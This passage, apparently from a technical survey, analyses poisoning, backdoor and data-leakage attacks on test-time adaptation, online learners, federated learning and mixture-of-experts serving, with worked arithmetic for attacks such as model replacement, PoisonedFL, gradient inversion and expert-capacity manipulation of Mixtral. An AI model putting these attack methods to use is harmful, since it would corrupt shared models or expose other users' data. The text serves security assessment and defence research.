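Su and colleagues argue that it did. Once they removed access to the live model and to other people's images, the two earlier attacks barely affected the more careful adaptation methods.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older attack by Wu and colleagues, which works through the batch statistics. TENT replaces these with every new batch, so an attack built around them should do little to later batches. Its weak results in this test don't measure the danger to people in the same batch. Su and colleagues also gave their own attack an updated local copy of the model, while the older attacks had to use the original weights, but this made little difference. Adding both the updated copy and the constraint on middle layers raised TENT's error only from 26.0% to 27.0% under Wu and colleagues' attack, and from 33.8% to 38.8% under TePA.

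RTTDP also lets the attacker change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost ten times the limit of 8/255 in some other studies. Su and colleagues point out that heavy corruption makes such changes harder to see, but an operator might notice them in clear images.

Rifat, Ashdown and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation*, question the assumption that an attacker knows the true labels of the other images in the batch. Wu and colleagues' attack for raising errors across the whole batch uses these labels, which even an insider wouldn't have. When the attacker had to use the model's own predictions as labels, the attack nearly stopped working. Against test-time batch normalisation on CIFAR-10-C, the error rate was 34.1% with true labels, 21.0% with predicted labels and 20.0% with no attack.

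The Feature Collapse Attack (FCA) replaces the older attack and needs no labels. It targets features, the numbers in the last layer before the model chooses a class, which normally form a tight cluster for images of the same class. FCA searches for malicious images that make the model's update move other images' features away from their cluster and towards the average of the whole batch. It is also designed to change each image's features as much as possible. With 40 malicious images in a batch of 200, FCA raised the error rate to 38.9%, higher than the older attack achieved with true labels.

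FCA also works without access to the current weights, producing an error rate of 36.0% with only the original weights. The attacker's share of the batch mattered more. Against TENT, the error rate rose from 19.7% with no attack to 24.8% when the attacker controlled 5% of the batch, 30.0% at 10%, 38.0% at 20% and 48.2% at 40%.

These figures describe same-batch influence, because each batch is a separate trial. They also rest on the strong assumption that the attacker can read the untouched images in the batch. The published FCA algorithm calculates its loss from those images, although Nguyen and Nguyen list FCA among the attacks that need no access to user data.

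FCA's results add to the earlier evidence that hiding the current weights is weak protection. Hiding other users' images helps more, but RTTDP shows that an attacker can succeed without them when the system adapts as freely as TENT does. *R.I.P* (2024) claims that another attack can make continually adapting models collapse without any knowledge of their internals. The attack exploits the random changes that many such methods make to images during training, and streams that aren't a random sample of the images the model should expect. According to the paper, an ordinary user could send such a stream by accident.

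CoTTA and ROID resisted every attack on CIFAR-10-C in Su and colleagues' tests, which is the strongest evidence that the risk is overstated. But a method that keeps its overall accuracy can still fail for a chosen victim, as weight averaging sometimes did against Nguyen and Nguyen's targeted attack.

### What a reset costs

The most direct way to stop carried influence is to throw the changes away and return to the original model. If the system does this after every input, nothing carries over, but neither do the benefits of adapting. The TTT experiments show how much is at stake:

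| Test images (CIFAR-10-C) | No adaptation | Adapting to each image, then resetting | Keeping changes from 1,000 earlier images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 71.4% | 73.9% | 81.9% |
| Altered contrast | 83.6% | 84.0% | 88.4% |

On foggy images, resetting each time keeps only 2.5 of the 10.5 points that adaptation can gain. With altered contrast, it keeps 0.4 of 4.8 points.

A system can reset less often, say after every thousand inputs. This limits how long an attack can last, but if a reset also restarts DUA's schedule of weights, the first ten inputs afterwards again make up more than half of the stored statistics. An attacker who can predict the resets would then know when to send malicious inputs. An operator could avoid this by giving early inputs less weight or by processing trusted images first.

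Rifat and colleagues note that frequent resets would remove threats like TePA, which depend on poison spread over consecutive batches. Resets do not stop FCA, which takes effect before the batch is finished.

CoTTA returns a random 1% of the weights to their original values at each update, rather than resetting them all at once. On average, this removes half of any earlier change within 69 updates, even if later inputs do nothing to reverse it. In Su and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10-C, adding this random restoration to simple entropy minimisation cut the error rate from 73.9% to 50.7% under the high-entropy attack, and from 54.1% to 29.7% under the low-entropy attack. Under the high-entropy attack, the model still did worse than one that never adapts.

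### Filters and slower updates

A filter tries to keep malicious inputs out of the update. Su and colleagues tested one that skips any image whose entropy exceeds 5% of the maximum. With ten classes, the model has to be about 98% sure of its answer before it learns from an image. The filter was much better at stopping uncertain images than confidently wrong ones:

| Defence | Error, low-entropy attack | Error, high-entropy attack |
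|---|---|---|
| Entropy minimisation alone | 54.1% | 73.9% |
| With the entropy filter | 46.2% | 35.9% |
| With the filter and altered copies of each image | 24.0% | 20.1% |
| With the filter, altered copies and averaged weights | 20.2% | 19.8% |

Training the model to give the same answer for each image and a slightly altered copy helped most against the low-entropy attack. A malicious pattern that depends on exact pixel values may stop working when the image is altered.

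The system keeps a second model whose weights are a running average of the adapting model's weights. At each update, each averaged weight becomes 99.9% of its previous value plus 0.1% of the adapting model's value. If an attack changes the adapting model for one update, the average barely moves. If the change persists, half of it reaches the average after 693 updates. Averaging therefore delays the damage and gives an operator time to notice it. It also delays recovery, because the damage fades from the average at the same slow rate.

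None of these measures seems to reduce accuracy much on the benchmarks. CoTTA, which combines altered copies, averaging and random restoration, had a lower error rate than TENT when there was no attack. It needs more computation, since every copy requires another pass through the model. The effect of filtering on accuracy is less clear. In tests without an attack, EATA, which uses filtering alongside other techniques, had an error rate 1.7 points lower than TENT's in Su and colleagues' experiments and 3.3 points higher in Rifat and colleagues' experiments.

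Filters did little against FCA. Its malicious images have low entropy and gradients about as large as those of benign images, so neither measure can tell them apart. Blending in stored statistics also helped less than it had against the older attack. Giving the stored values 80% of the weight lowered the error rate under FCA from 38.9% to 34.2% for test-time batch normalisation. MedBN was largely ineffective.

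Cong and colleagues tried four other defences with TTT. Three failed to stop the decline: reducing the number of colour levels, compressing the images, and randomly resizing and padding them. The fourth, training the model on poisoned images in advance, stopped it but lowered the model's ordinary accuracy and made each round of training about 13 times slower.

### Planning an attack on an online learner

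An online learner updates on labelled data as it arrives. A language model would be similar if its provider regularly retrained it on customers' conversations, though weeks might pass between an input and the update.

If θₜ stands for the model's parameters after t updates, each new input x changes them by a rule F:

θₜ₊₁ = F(θₜ, xₜ)

An attacker who knows F can treat poisoning as a control problem, choosing a sequence of inputs that brings θ to a harmful value at the right time with as little effort as possible. For example, to have the running estimate at 1.0 or higher when the victim's input arrives, the attacker can send a 10 immediately beforehand. If ten inputs of 0 will come in between, they need to send a 28.7 instead. If the system rejects anything above 10, they need four 10s in a row before the 0s.

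Traditional poisoning research assumes the attacker can see and alter the whole training set at once. Su and colleagues credit Zhang, Zhu and Lessard's 2020 work on online poisoning with dropping that assumption, though the attacker still needs to know how the model updates. Cong and colleagues say that earlier attacks on online learners assumed full access to the model and some knowledge of the test data. These attacks are therefore more realistic for an insider than for an ordinary customer.

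### Preparing a model for one damaging batch

The attacks described so far do their damage gradually, so an operator who tracks accuracy might notice in time. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang et al., 2021) presents an attack designed to avoid this detection. Early updates leave the model's accuracy almost unchanged but make the model much more sensitive to one particular batch, which the attacker sends last.

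A model with only two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose its output is a × b and the correct output is 1. The weights a = 1, b = 1 and the weights a = 0.2, b = 5 both give this output, so nobody could tell the two models apart by their output alone. The attacker then sends an example with the false target −1. The loss is ½(ab + 1)², so the gradient is (ab + 1) × b for a and (ab + 1) × a for b. The table shows each model's output after one step with a learning rate of 0.1.

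| Weights before the step | Output before | Output after | Output after, with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| a = 0.2, b = 5 | 1 | −3.97 | 0.50 |

The same false example weakens the first model's answer but reverses the second's, because the second model's large b multiplies both the gradient for a and the effect of any change in a.

The last column shows the results with gradient clipping, a common safeguard that shrinks a gradient if it is longer than a set limit, here 1. Clipping prevents the reversal, but the prepared model's output still moves by 0.50, compared with 0.14 for the other model. Clipping limits how far the weights can move, but the preparation has increased how much a given weight change affects the output.

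This example skips the hardest part, finding ordinary-looking inputs whose updates bring the model into the sensitive state. A later study on detecting such attacks, *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023), explains that the attacker optimises the preparatory inputs and the final batch together. The attacker also adjusts this data to the model's current state, so they need to follow the training closely.

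*Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* reports that the final batch can ruin a model in one update, before a monitor could react. Pang and colleagues also tested gradient clipping and several methods of detecting unusual data, and found that preparation helped the attack get past them. These 2021 experiments show that the mechanism works, but they are poor evidence of how vulnerable a current service is, particularly one that gives outsiders little information about its training.

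Stable accuracy in the past doesn't prove that the next update is safe. An operator could catch a sudden collapse in accuracy by testing each updated model on trusted, labelled examples before using it, but this delays every update and requires labels that an adapting system may not have.

### Genuine samples in a harmful order

An attacker may be able to shift the running estimate just by reordering inputs, without altering any data. Suppose the estimate starts at 0 and receives ten genuine inputs of 10 and ten of 0. It ends at 2.3 if the 10s come first and at 6.5 if they come last, though the true average is 5. The DUA experiment with 500 poisoned and 500 honest images showed the same sensitivity to order in a real network.

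The way training data is grouped into batches can also do harm. *Mole Recruitment* describes an attack on image classifiers that changes neither the images nor their labels. The attacker finds "moles", training images that closely resemble those of another class, such as an unusually dog-like cat, and puts the right number of them into the training batches. This significantly lowered accuracy on the class under attack, both in ordinary training and in continual learning, where a model learns from a sequence of new data.

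Inspecting individual samples can't detect an attack that works only through their order and grouping, because each sample is genuine and correctly labeled. An assessor has to ask who controls the order and grouping. A customer of a shared service may only be able to choose when to send inputs, while an employee or supplier who manages the training data could have much more control. Shuffling helps if the operator does it after the last point at which an outsider can affect the order. However, the operator must hold inputs back until there are enough to shuffle, which isn't always possible in a system that must answer immediately.

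### What a change in the model reveals

Carried influence can disclose data as well as spoil results. Suppose an attacker sees the running estimate move from 0.40 to 0.86 after someone else's input. Rearranging the update rule gives the input:

(0.86 − 0.9 × 0.40) / 0.1 = 5

If the system rounds the estimate to two decimal places, the attacker still knows that the input was between 4.9 and 5.1. Averaging provides more protection. If the update used the mean of 200 people's inputs, the attacker would learn only that mean. Even an attacker who knew the other 199 inputs could estimate the last one only to within about ±19, because recovering it from the mean multiplies the rounding error by 200.

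A neural network's stored values are harder to read, but an attacker can submit the same images before and after an update and compare the answers. In an adapting system, these test images may also change the model, and other users' inputs change it further. Still, Su and colleagues were able to use the answers to keep their local copy close to the live model. They used the copy to poison the model, not to recover anyone's data, so their result doesn't show how much one customer could learn about another's images.

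An assessor can check for this with the two-batch swap test described earlier, using a fixed set of test images as the target. Fewer decimal places in the answers, larger batches and less frequent updates make any trace of the earlier batch harder to detect. An attacker who receives the updated parameters can compare them directly, and in federated learning every participant receives them by design.

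## Federated learning: influence through the shared update

Federated learning keeps data on participants' devices or within their organisations, but a central server combines their updates into one shared model. One participant can therefore influence the results for everyone who uses that model, including people who never contributed to it. The updates can also reveal information about the data used to compute them.

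### A round of federated averaging

Training proceeds in rounds. The standard method, federated averaging, repeats four steps:

1. The server picks some of the participants, or clients, and sends them the current model θ.
2. Each client i trains θ on its own data, usually for several passes, and ends up with its own version θᵢ.
3. The client sends back its update, Δᵢ = θᵢ − θ.
4. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the model:

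θ ← θ + η · Σᵢ wᵢ Δᵢ

Here η is the server's learning rate, and wᵢ is client i's share of the samples used in that round. An attacker can exploit these weights if the server relies on clients to report how much data they have. If nine clients report 1,000 samples each and an attacker falsely reports 9,000, the attacker gets half of the total weight.

In federated learning, "batch" could refer to the set of client updates that the server combines in a round, or to the set of samples over which a client averages to compute a gradient during its own training. The samples on a phone usually all belong to its owner, but those in a hospital belong to many patients, so a gradient that leaves the hospital already mixes several people's data.

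*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar et al., 2025) distinguishes two kinds of deployment. In cross-device learning, the clients are phones or other small devices, numbering from a few thousand to billions, and the server picks a tiny fraction of them for each round. In cross-silo learning, up to about 100 organisations, such as banks or hospitals, all take part in every round. A malicious hospital can therefore contribute to every round, while an attacker who controls one phone may wait a long time to be selected.

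### Ten updates to one number

Suppose ten clients with equal weights each send an update to a single parameter. Nine send +1, and the tenth, an attacker, sends −19. The mean is (9 − 19)/10 = −1, so the parameter moves in the opposite direction from nine of the ten updates. The server could combine the same updates in other ways:

| Rule | What the server does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Averages all ten updates | −1 |
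| Clipping to 1 | Shrinks any update larger than 1 in size, then averages | 0.8 |
| Median | Takes the middle value | 1 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the largest and smallest values, then averages the rest | 1 |
| Krum | Keeps the one update that lies closest to its neighbours | 1 |

In *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), Blanchard and colleagues proved that no fixed weighted sum can withstand even one client that is free to send anything. Suppose the server computes Σ λᵢΔᵢ, where none of the weights λᵢ is zero, and attacker k wants the result to be u. The attacker sends

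Δₖ = (u − Σᵢ≠ₖ λᵢΔᵢ) / λₖ

When the server multiplies the attacker's update by λₖ and adds the honest terms, the honest terms cancel, leaving u. In the example, every weight is 0.1 and the honest terms add up to 0.9, so a result of −1 requires an update of (−1 − 0.9)/0.1 = −19. Different weights would change only the number the attacker has to send. The attacker must know the other updates to produce exactly u, but can ruin the model without knowing them by sending any very large number.

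The proof assumes a fixed weighted sum, so it doesn't cover clipping, the median, trimmed means or Krum. In these methods, an update's influence depends on its size or on how it compares with the other updates.

### Replacing the whole model

An attacker can use the same arithmetic to install a model of their choice. Bagdasaryan and colleagues called this attack model replacement in *How to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2020). The attacker first trains a model X that does its ordinary job well but misbehaves on certain inputs, such as pictures of cars in front of a striped background. If n clients have equal weight and η is 1, the attacker then sends n · (X − θ). The server divides this by n and adds the result to θ, which gives X plus the other clients' contributions.

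The attack works best late in training, when the honest updates are small. Suppose ten clients share a parameter that now equals 5, and the attacker wants it to be 3. The attacker sends −20. If the honest updates are all close to zero, the parameter moves to 3. If the other nine clients are each still sending +1, it only moves to 3.9, and the attacker needs a larger update or another round.

Clipping directly addresses this. With a limit of 1, the attacker can move the parameter by at most 0.1 per round, so the change from 5 to 3 takes at least 20 rounds. A real update contains millions of numbers, and the server clips them together by multiplying each one by τ/‖Δ‖ whenever the update's length ‖Δ‖ exceeds a threshold τ.

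### Attacks designed for a particular rule

Honest clients' updates vary, so a careful attacker can send a malicious update that falls within their range. Suppose eight honest clients send 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6, which average 1.0, and two attackers join them. The trimmed mean now drops the two lowest and two highest values. For each update, Krum adds up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of updates and f is the number of attackers it allows for. It keeps the update with the lowest total. Here n is 10 and f is 2, so Krum uses six neighbours.

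| Both attackers send | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −19 | −3.0 | 0.9 | 0.83 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.94 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Krum ignores the −19s, but when both attackers send 0.7, it selects one of their updates. The two updates are identical and have honest updates close by on both sides, so each gets a score of 0.29, compared with 0.42 for an honest 1.0. If the attackers had sent 0.65, their updates would have been too far out, and Krum would have chosen an honest 0.8.

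Published attacks search for this boundary in models with many parameters. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) describes one called Little Is Enough, which starts from the average honest update and shifts each number by a small multiple of its standard deviation. In a stronger attack, DYN-OPT, the attacker picks a harmful direction and moves as far along it as the server's rule allows. The attacker can estimate the honest updates from data on the devices they control, though some studies assume the attacker can see every client's update.

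The table also shows that robust rules reduce an attacker's influence without removing it. The trimmed mean stays at 0.83 or above however low a value the attackers send, but 0.83 is still below 1.0. An attacker who pushes the same parameter in the same direction every round can make a small bias grow large.

### Honest clients that look like attackers

A server can detect an unusual update but not the reason for it. Suppose eight clients send +1 and two send −1 because their owners write in a dialect that the other eight don't use. The mean is 0.6, so the two still have some influence. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all return 1, so the model learns nothing from those two people in that round, and its predictions may remain worse for them.

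Such differences are normal. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of hospitals, whose patients differ because people with different diseases choose different hospitals.

Shejwalkar and colleagues compared the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 image classifier trained with several rules for combining updates from 1,000 clients that held different mixes of data. Averaging, clipping and trimmed means all reached 86.6%. Multi-Krum, which keeps and averages several updates, reached 86.2%, and the median reached 84.2%. Krum, which keeps only one update in each round, reached 46.9%, so adopting it could reduce accuracy more than many attacks would.

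### The case that realistic attacks mostly fail

Laboratory studies commonly let the attacker control 20% or more of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that 25% of the roughly one billion installations of Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, would be 250 million devices. They consider two kinds of attacker realistic. One poisons the training data on up to 0.1% of the devices and lets the ordinary software compute the updates. The other breaks into up to 0.01% of the devices and writes the updates directly. The second limit is lower because that attack costs much more. Both limits are estimates based on surveys and conversations with experts, not on counts of compromised phones.

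Both attackers tried to lower accuracy on all inputs. The results below are for plain averaging, with no defence.

| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | Poisoned data, 0.1% of clients | Altered updates, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (small images) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

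These figures come from the paper's introduction. Its results section gives different losses for FEMNIST, of about 5 points for poisoned data and 2 points for altered updates.

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice, contrary to the common belief that one malicious client can stop a model from learning. Their conclusion is consistent with Blanchard and colleagues' proof, which applies to a round in which the attacker takes part. Most rounds in Shejwalkar and colleagues' experiments had no attacker. With 50 clients per round and 0.01% of clients compromised, the server picks a compromised client about once in 200 rounds.

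That protection weakens in larger rounds. Shejwalkar and colleagues mention production systems that use up to 5,000 clients at a time, and at that size 39% of rounds would include a compromised client. They also record the best accuracy the model reaches in any round, which favours plain averaging because a model that learns well for 200 rounds and then collapses keeps its earlier score. An operator who saves old versions could restore the one from before the collapse, but could not safely continue training without a defence. Losses of 9 or 10 points are also hard to describe as high robustness.

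The evidence for defences that need little computation is stronger. With clipping, multi-Krum or trimmed means, no attack at the realistic percentages reduced accuracy by more than one point. In most settings this held even when 1% of clients were malicious. When attacks ran for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients altering their updates, multi-Krum and trimmed means were unaffected, and clipping lost less than 5%. Clipping takes much less computation than multi-Krum, which has to compare every pair of updates. Capping how much data each client can train on also made poisoned data far less harmful.

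Shejwalkar and colleagues dismiss the threat of altered updates in cross-silo learning, arguing that banks and hospitals have contracts with one another and professionally maintained software. This argument is about incentives, and no experiment tests it. An organisation whose partners are also its competitors may not find it reassuring.

### Fake clients

The estimate of 0.01% assumes that an attacker has to break into real people's phones. *MPAF* (2022) introduced an attack that uses fake clients instead. The fake clients have no genuine data and have access only to the models the server sends them. In each round, they push the shared model towards a random model.

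Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, found that malicious updates in attacks such as MPAF partly cancel out across rounds. More than 35% of the numbers in a malicious MPAF update changed sign from one round to the next. Their attack, PoisonedFL, assigns each parameter a random direction at the start, up or down, and keeps pushing it that way. The fake clients need no knowledge of honest updates or of the server's defence.

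The attacker adjusts the strength of the attack by watching the shared model. If the server were filtering out the malicious updates, only about half of the parameters would move in the directions the attacker chose. For 10,000 parameters, that would be about 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. If more than about 5,116 have moved in those directions over the last 50 rounds, the attacker concludes that the updates are affecting the model and keeps the same strength. Otherwise, the attacker reduces it by 30% to make the updates less conspicuous.

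Xie, Fang and Gong simulated 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones, with a tenth of all clients taking part in each round. They tested PoisonedFL on five datasets against plain averaging and eight defences, including clipping, trimmed means and multi-Krum. In 29 of the 45 combinations, the final model was little or no better than random guessing. They then designed a defence that looks for clients whose updates keep the same signs, and evaded it by flipping a small random portion of the signs in each round.

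An attacker can run fake Android phones on an ordinary computer, so running 240 of them may be feasible. The same proportion of Gboard's installations would be 200 million. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems already keep fake accounts out, and argue that a company that lets in millions of them should fix its registration checks first. Most of the disagreement stems from this assumption. Xie, Fang and Gong's experiment is more relevant to a small project with open enrolment, while Shejwalkar and colleagues' conditions are closer to those of a large service that verifies devices.

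### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent attack papers still mostly assume many malicious clients. *Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) presents an attack that steers a model to an accuracy the attacker chooses. In one test with plain averaging, the attack reduced a model's accuracy from 66.6% to 30.7%, close to the target of 30%. This control could help an attacker cause a decline small enough to pass unnoticed. However, the tests varied the malicious share only between 5% and 20%. *XFED* (2026) describes an attack in which malicious clients don't need to coordinate. One of its simulations is closer to a real deployment, with 10,000 clients and 1% of them taking part in each round. The damage grew with the share of malicious clients. FLTrust, a defence in which the server compares each update with one it computes from a small trusted dataset, stopped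 the attack at lower malicious shares but became less effective as the share rose.

Studies of defences also have problems. Khan and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Back to the Drawing Board*, reviewed 50 papers on defences. About 30% used only MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which models resist poisoning unusually well, and 40% tested only simple attacks. Easy tests can make a defence look strong, just as giving the attacker too many clients can make an attack look dangerous.

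Chen and colleagues tested six backdoor attacks, which Shejwalkar and colleagues had left out. In a backdoor attack, the model keeps working normally except on inputs the attacker has chosen. Chen and colleagues used 100 clients with uneven data and unreliable connections, picked 10 at random for each round, and made 1% to 10% of the clients malicious. They averaged each attack's success over the last tenth of training, because an attack can succeed in the final round by luck.

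Random selection of clients is enough to rule out some common assumptions about attacks. When each round uses ten of 100 clients, Chen and colleagues calculate that an attacker would need to control about 70 clients to hold at least four of the ten places in 99% of rounds. The chance that a particular client is selected in five consecutive rounds is one in 100,000.

Attacks that had succeeded almost everywhere under ideal conditions became unreliable. On Texas100, a set of hospital records, one attack remained consistently effective and three others had little success. One of those three reached a high success rate on shopping records at one proportion of malicious clients, but the model's ordinary accuracy also collapsed, which an operator would notice. Several attacks still worked well on images and text, so a low risk of general damage does not rule out a backdoor.

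Model replacement was among the attacks that did badly on both sets of records, but it depends on attackers enlarging their updates. Chen and colleagues did not allow this because, they say, enlarged updates visibly harm ordinary accuracy. Their result is weak evidence of how the attack would perform if the attacker took that risk and the server didn't clip updates.

Many federated learning servers may not clip the updates they receive. Of the 14 platforms in Chen and colleagues' survey, only three list a defence against poisoning, and all 14 offer plain averaging. The survey covers what the platforms provide, so an organisation could have added its own clipping.

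### How a gradient reveals the data behind it

A client's update can also expose its data to whoever sees the update. If a neuron computes z = w·x + b from an input x, and δ is the rate at which the loss changes with z, then the gradient is δx for the weights w and δ for the bias b. Dividing the first by the second gives x exactly. For example, if x is (2, 5) and δ is 0.4, the client sends (0.8, 2.0) and 0.4, from which the server can recover (2, 5).

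Researchers expected averaging to prevent this. Suppose the client has a second sample, (6, 3), with a δ of 0.1, and sends the average of the two gradients. The weight gradient is now (0.7, 1.15) and the bias gradient is 0.25. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives (2.8, 4.6), a mixture of the two samples that matches neither.

A deep network has thousands of neurons, and each mixes the samples in different proportions, so the full gradient contains far more information than one ratio. In gradient inversion, the attacker guesses a batch of images, calculates the gradient they would produce, and adjusts their pixels to bring that gradient closer to the client's real one. If the gradients match closely enough, the guesses may resemble the client's images. The 2021 attack by Yin and colleagues works in this general way.

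Batch normalisation can make the search easier. Foerster and colleagues note that Yin and colleagues' attack also used batch-normalisation statistics. A client's update may include the stored mean and variance of every channel, since these are part of the model. A server that has the old and new stored values can calculate the batch's own mean and variance by rearranging the update rule, as with the running estimate in the previous section. It can then reject guesses that don't produce those statistics.

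In a very small batch, a channel's mean and variance can reveal the individual values behind them. If a channel has one value per image, and two images give a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, the values must be 1 and 3. With three images, many combinations fit. Batch normalization, which helps one sample influence another during training, therefore also helps an observer separate the samples afterwards.

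### A server that designs the model

A malicious server can do better than guess, because it chooses the model that clients train. In the two-sample example, it could send a neuron that adds the two features, subtracts 8, and applies a ReLU. The sample (2, 5) gives −1 before the ReLU, so its gradient is zero, while (6, 3) gives +1 and produces a gradient. The neuron's average gradient is (0.3, 0.15) for the weights and 0.05 for the bias, and dividing the first by the second recovers (6, 3) exactly.

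To recover the other sample, the server adds a second neuron with a threshold of 6, which both samples activate, and connects it to the rest of the model in the same way. Subtracting the first neuron's gradients from the second's leaves (0.4, 1.0) and 0.2, and dividing the former by the latter gives the other sample, (2, 5). With many neurons at closely spaced thresholds, a server could separate most samples in a larger batch, as long as few fall between the same two thresholds.

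Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the clients' updates. However, a server that controls every other client in a round can subtract their updates from the sum to recover the remaining client's update. The protocol also makes poisoning harder to stop, because defenses such as the median and Krum require separate updates. An operator may therefore have to choose between protecting clients from the server and protecting them from each other, or use a more complex protocol. Differential privacy, which adds noise to the updates, is another option.

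### What averaging still protects

The two-sample example leaves out several obstacles. In federated averaging, a client usually takes many training steps before sending an update, so the server receives the total of many gradients, each computed from a slightly different model. A client may also inspect the model it receives, although few phone owners would be able to do this.

Large batches also help. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. A network with 25 million parameters produces a gradient of 25 million numbers, however many images the client averages. That is about as many numbers as 166 images contain, so in general the gradient alone can't determine every pixel of a larger batch. This doesn't make larger batches safe, because an attacker who knows what photographs usually look like doesn't need every pixel, and a few images may be enough for a malicious server.

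We have much less evidence about the risk of privacy attacks in real deployments than about the risk of poisoning. Chen and colleagues did not test privacy attacks, but they say the gap between research and practice may exist there too. An assessor should try gradient inversion on the deployed model, using the real batch size and number of local steps. If clients have reason to distrust their server, the assessor should separately test attacks by a dishonest server.

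### Clients that adapt during use

In November 2025, Iftee, Hasan and colleagues' *FedPoisonTTP* combined federated learning with test-time adaptation. As in the earlier sections, each client adapts the shared model to its own unlabelled inputs. It then sends the resulting changes to the server, which averages them. A malicious image first affects the results for other images in its batch, and the changes it causes in the client's model then reach every client through the shared model.

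The threat model has one malicious client, which sees its own data and the shared model but no other client's data or updates. It participates only when the server selects it. To avoid notice, it limits how much it changes each image and how large its updates are.

The attacker needs to predict how a poisoned update will affect the next shared model. It estimates what the other clients will send by averaging the model's recent changes and subtracting an estimate of its own contribution. If a parameter has been rising by 0.10 per round and the attacker contributed 0.02 of that, the other clients probably account for 0.08. The attacker adds its planned update to this figure to predict the model's next change, then corrects its method when the server sends out the real model.

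The attacker makes the poisoned images as in Su and colleagues' attack, in a high-entropy or low-entropy version. Here, the constraint on the middle layers also helps the damage carry over to clients with different data.

In the main experiments, five of the ten clients were malicious, and each poisoned half of every batch of 100. The table gives accuracy on unaltered images when the clients adapted with TENT.

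| Dataset | Are updates averaged? | No attack | Attack: honest clients | Attack: unaltered images at malicious clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | No | 81.1% | 81.0% | 74.3% |
| CIFAR-10-C | Yes | 81.2% | 78.0% | 75.4% |
| CIFAR-100-C | No | 68.6% | 67.2% | 52.9% |
| CIFAR-100-C | Yes | 68.1% | 55.2% | 56.1% |

Averaging the clients' updates spreads the harm to every client, when it would otherwise stay almost entirely within the malicious clients' own batches. On CIFAR-100-C, honest clients lose 13 points with averaging, while unaltered images at malicious clients do slightly better than without it because the honest updates dilute the attack.

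The damage was greater with CoTTA, which changes more of the model than TENT does. With averaging, accuracy at honest clients fell from 81.6% to 74.8% on CIFAR-10-C and from 65.9% to 50.7% on CIFAR-100-C. A model that never adapted scored 53.2% for the same clients on CIFAR-100-C, so the attack left them worse off than if they had not adapted. However, CoTTA's accuracy at honest clients also fell by 3.3 and 4.5 points when nobody shared updates and no attack could have reached them, which Iftee and colleagues don't explain. Part of the loss with averaging may therefore have another cause, such as differences between the clients in each group.

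Against TENT, an attacker with full access to the current weights and other clients' images lowered honest clients' accuracy by only about half a percentage point more than the restricted attacker did. The Distribution Invading Attack had almost no effect on honest clients' accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, probably because the batch statistics it targets never leave the malicious client under TENT.

Overall accuracy under attack was lower with smaller batches, falling on CIFAR-100-C from 63.5% with batches of 200 to 47.0% with batches of 10. These figures don't show how much of the decline the attacker caused, because smaller batches also meant more rounds (1,500 instead of 75), and adaptation may work less well with so few images even without an attack.

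The threat model assumes one malicious client, but the detailed results are for five out of ten. Iftee and colleagues write that a single malicious client causes a noticeable drop. They tested four ways of combining updates, none designed to resist poisoning, and all four gave nearly the same results. Clipping would be an obvious next test. A median would be less informative at this share of attackers, because its guarantee ends when half of the values are malicious.

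## Serving fixed models: expert capacity, number scales and fast arithmetic

One person's input can change the result for another in the same batch even if the system never updates its parameters or stored statistics. Some serving software makes the inputs in a batch share something limited, such as places at an expert or a scale for storing numbers. Other software adds different people's numbers together to reduce computation and relies on later subtraction to separate them. In every case, the attacker's input has to be in the same batch as the victim's.

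### When an expert is full

The router in a mixture-of-experts model scores every expert for each token and sends the token to the k experts with the highest scores. Mixtral-8x7B, a popular open model, has eight experts per layer and uses two of them for each token. Without a capacity limit, most tokens could go to one expert while the others sat idle. Hayes and colleagues give the usual limit as

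limit = round( k · C · T / n )

where T is the number of tokens in the batch and n the number of experts. If the router spread tokens evenly, each expert would receive kT/n of them. C is the slack, so C = 1.5 leaves room for half as many again.

Suppose Ann and Ben each send two tokens to a model with two experts. Each token goes to one expert, and C is 1, so each expert accepts at most two tokens. The software assigns places in batch order, and Ann's input comes first. Both of Ben's tokens prefer expert 1.

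| Ann's tokens prefer | Ben's first token | Ben's second token |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 2 and expert 2 | Expert 1 | Expert 1 |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | Expert 1 | No place |
| Expert 1 and expert 1 | No place | No place |

When a token's expert is full, some software sends the token to a less suitable expert. Other software drops the token, which skips this layer's experts and continues to the next layer unchanged. Ben's text is the same in all three rows, but the model processes it differently.

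Coming first in the batch doesn't fully protect an input if each token uses two experts. The software assigns every token's first choice before any second choices, so a later input's first choice can take the place that an earlier input's second choice would have filled.

### Changing a neighbour's answer

In the attack by Hayes and colleagues, the victim's prompt asked Mixtral to solve 1 + 1. The model's most likely next token was "2", at 25.9% probability, followed by "1", at about 20%. The prompt had 12 tokens, and the attacker's seven inputs brought the batch to 96 tokens. An even spread would have sent 24 tokens to each expert, and the researchers set the limit at 38 per expert.

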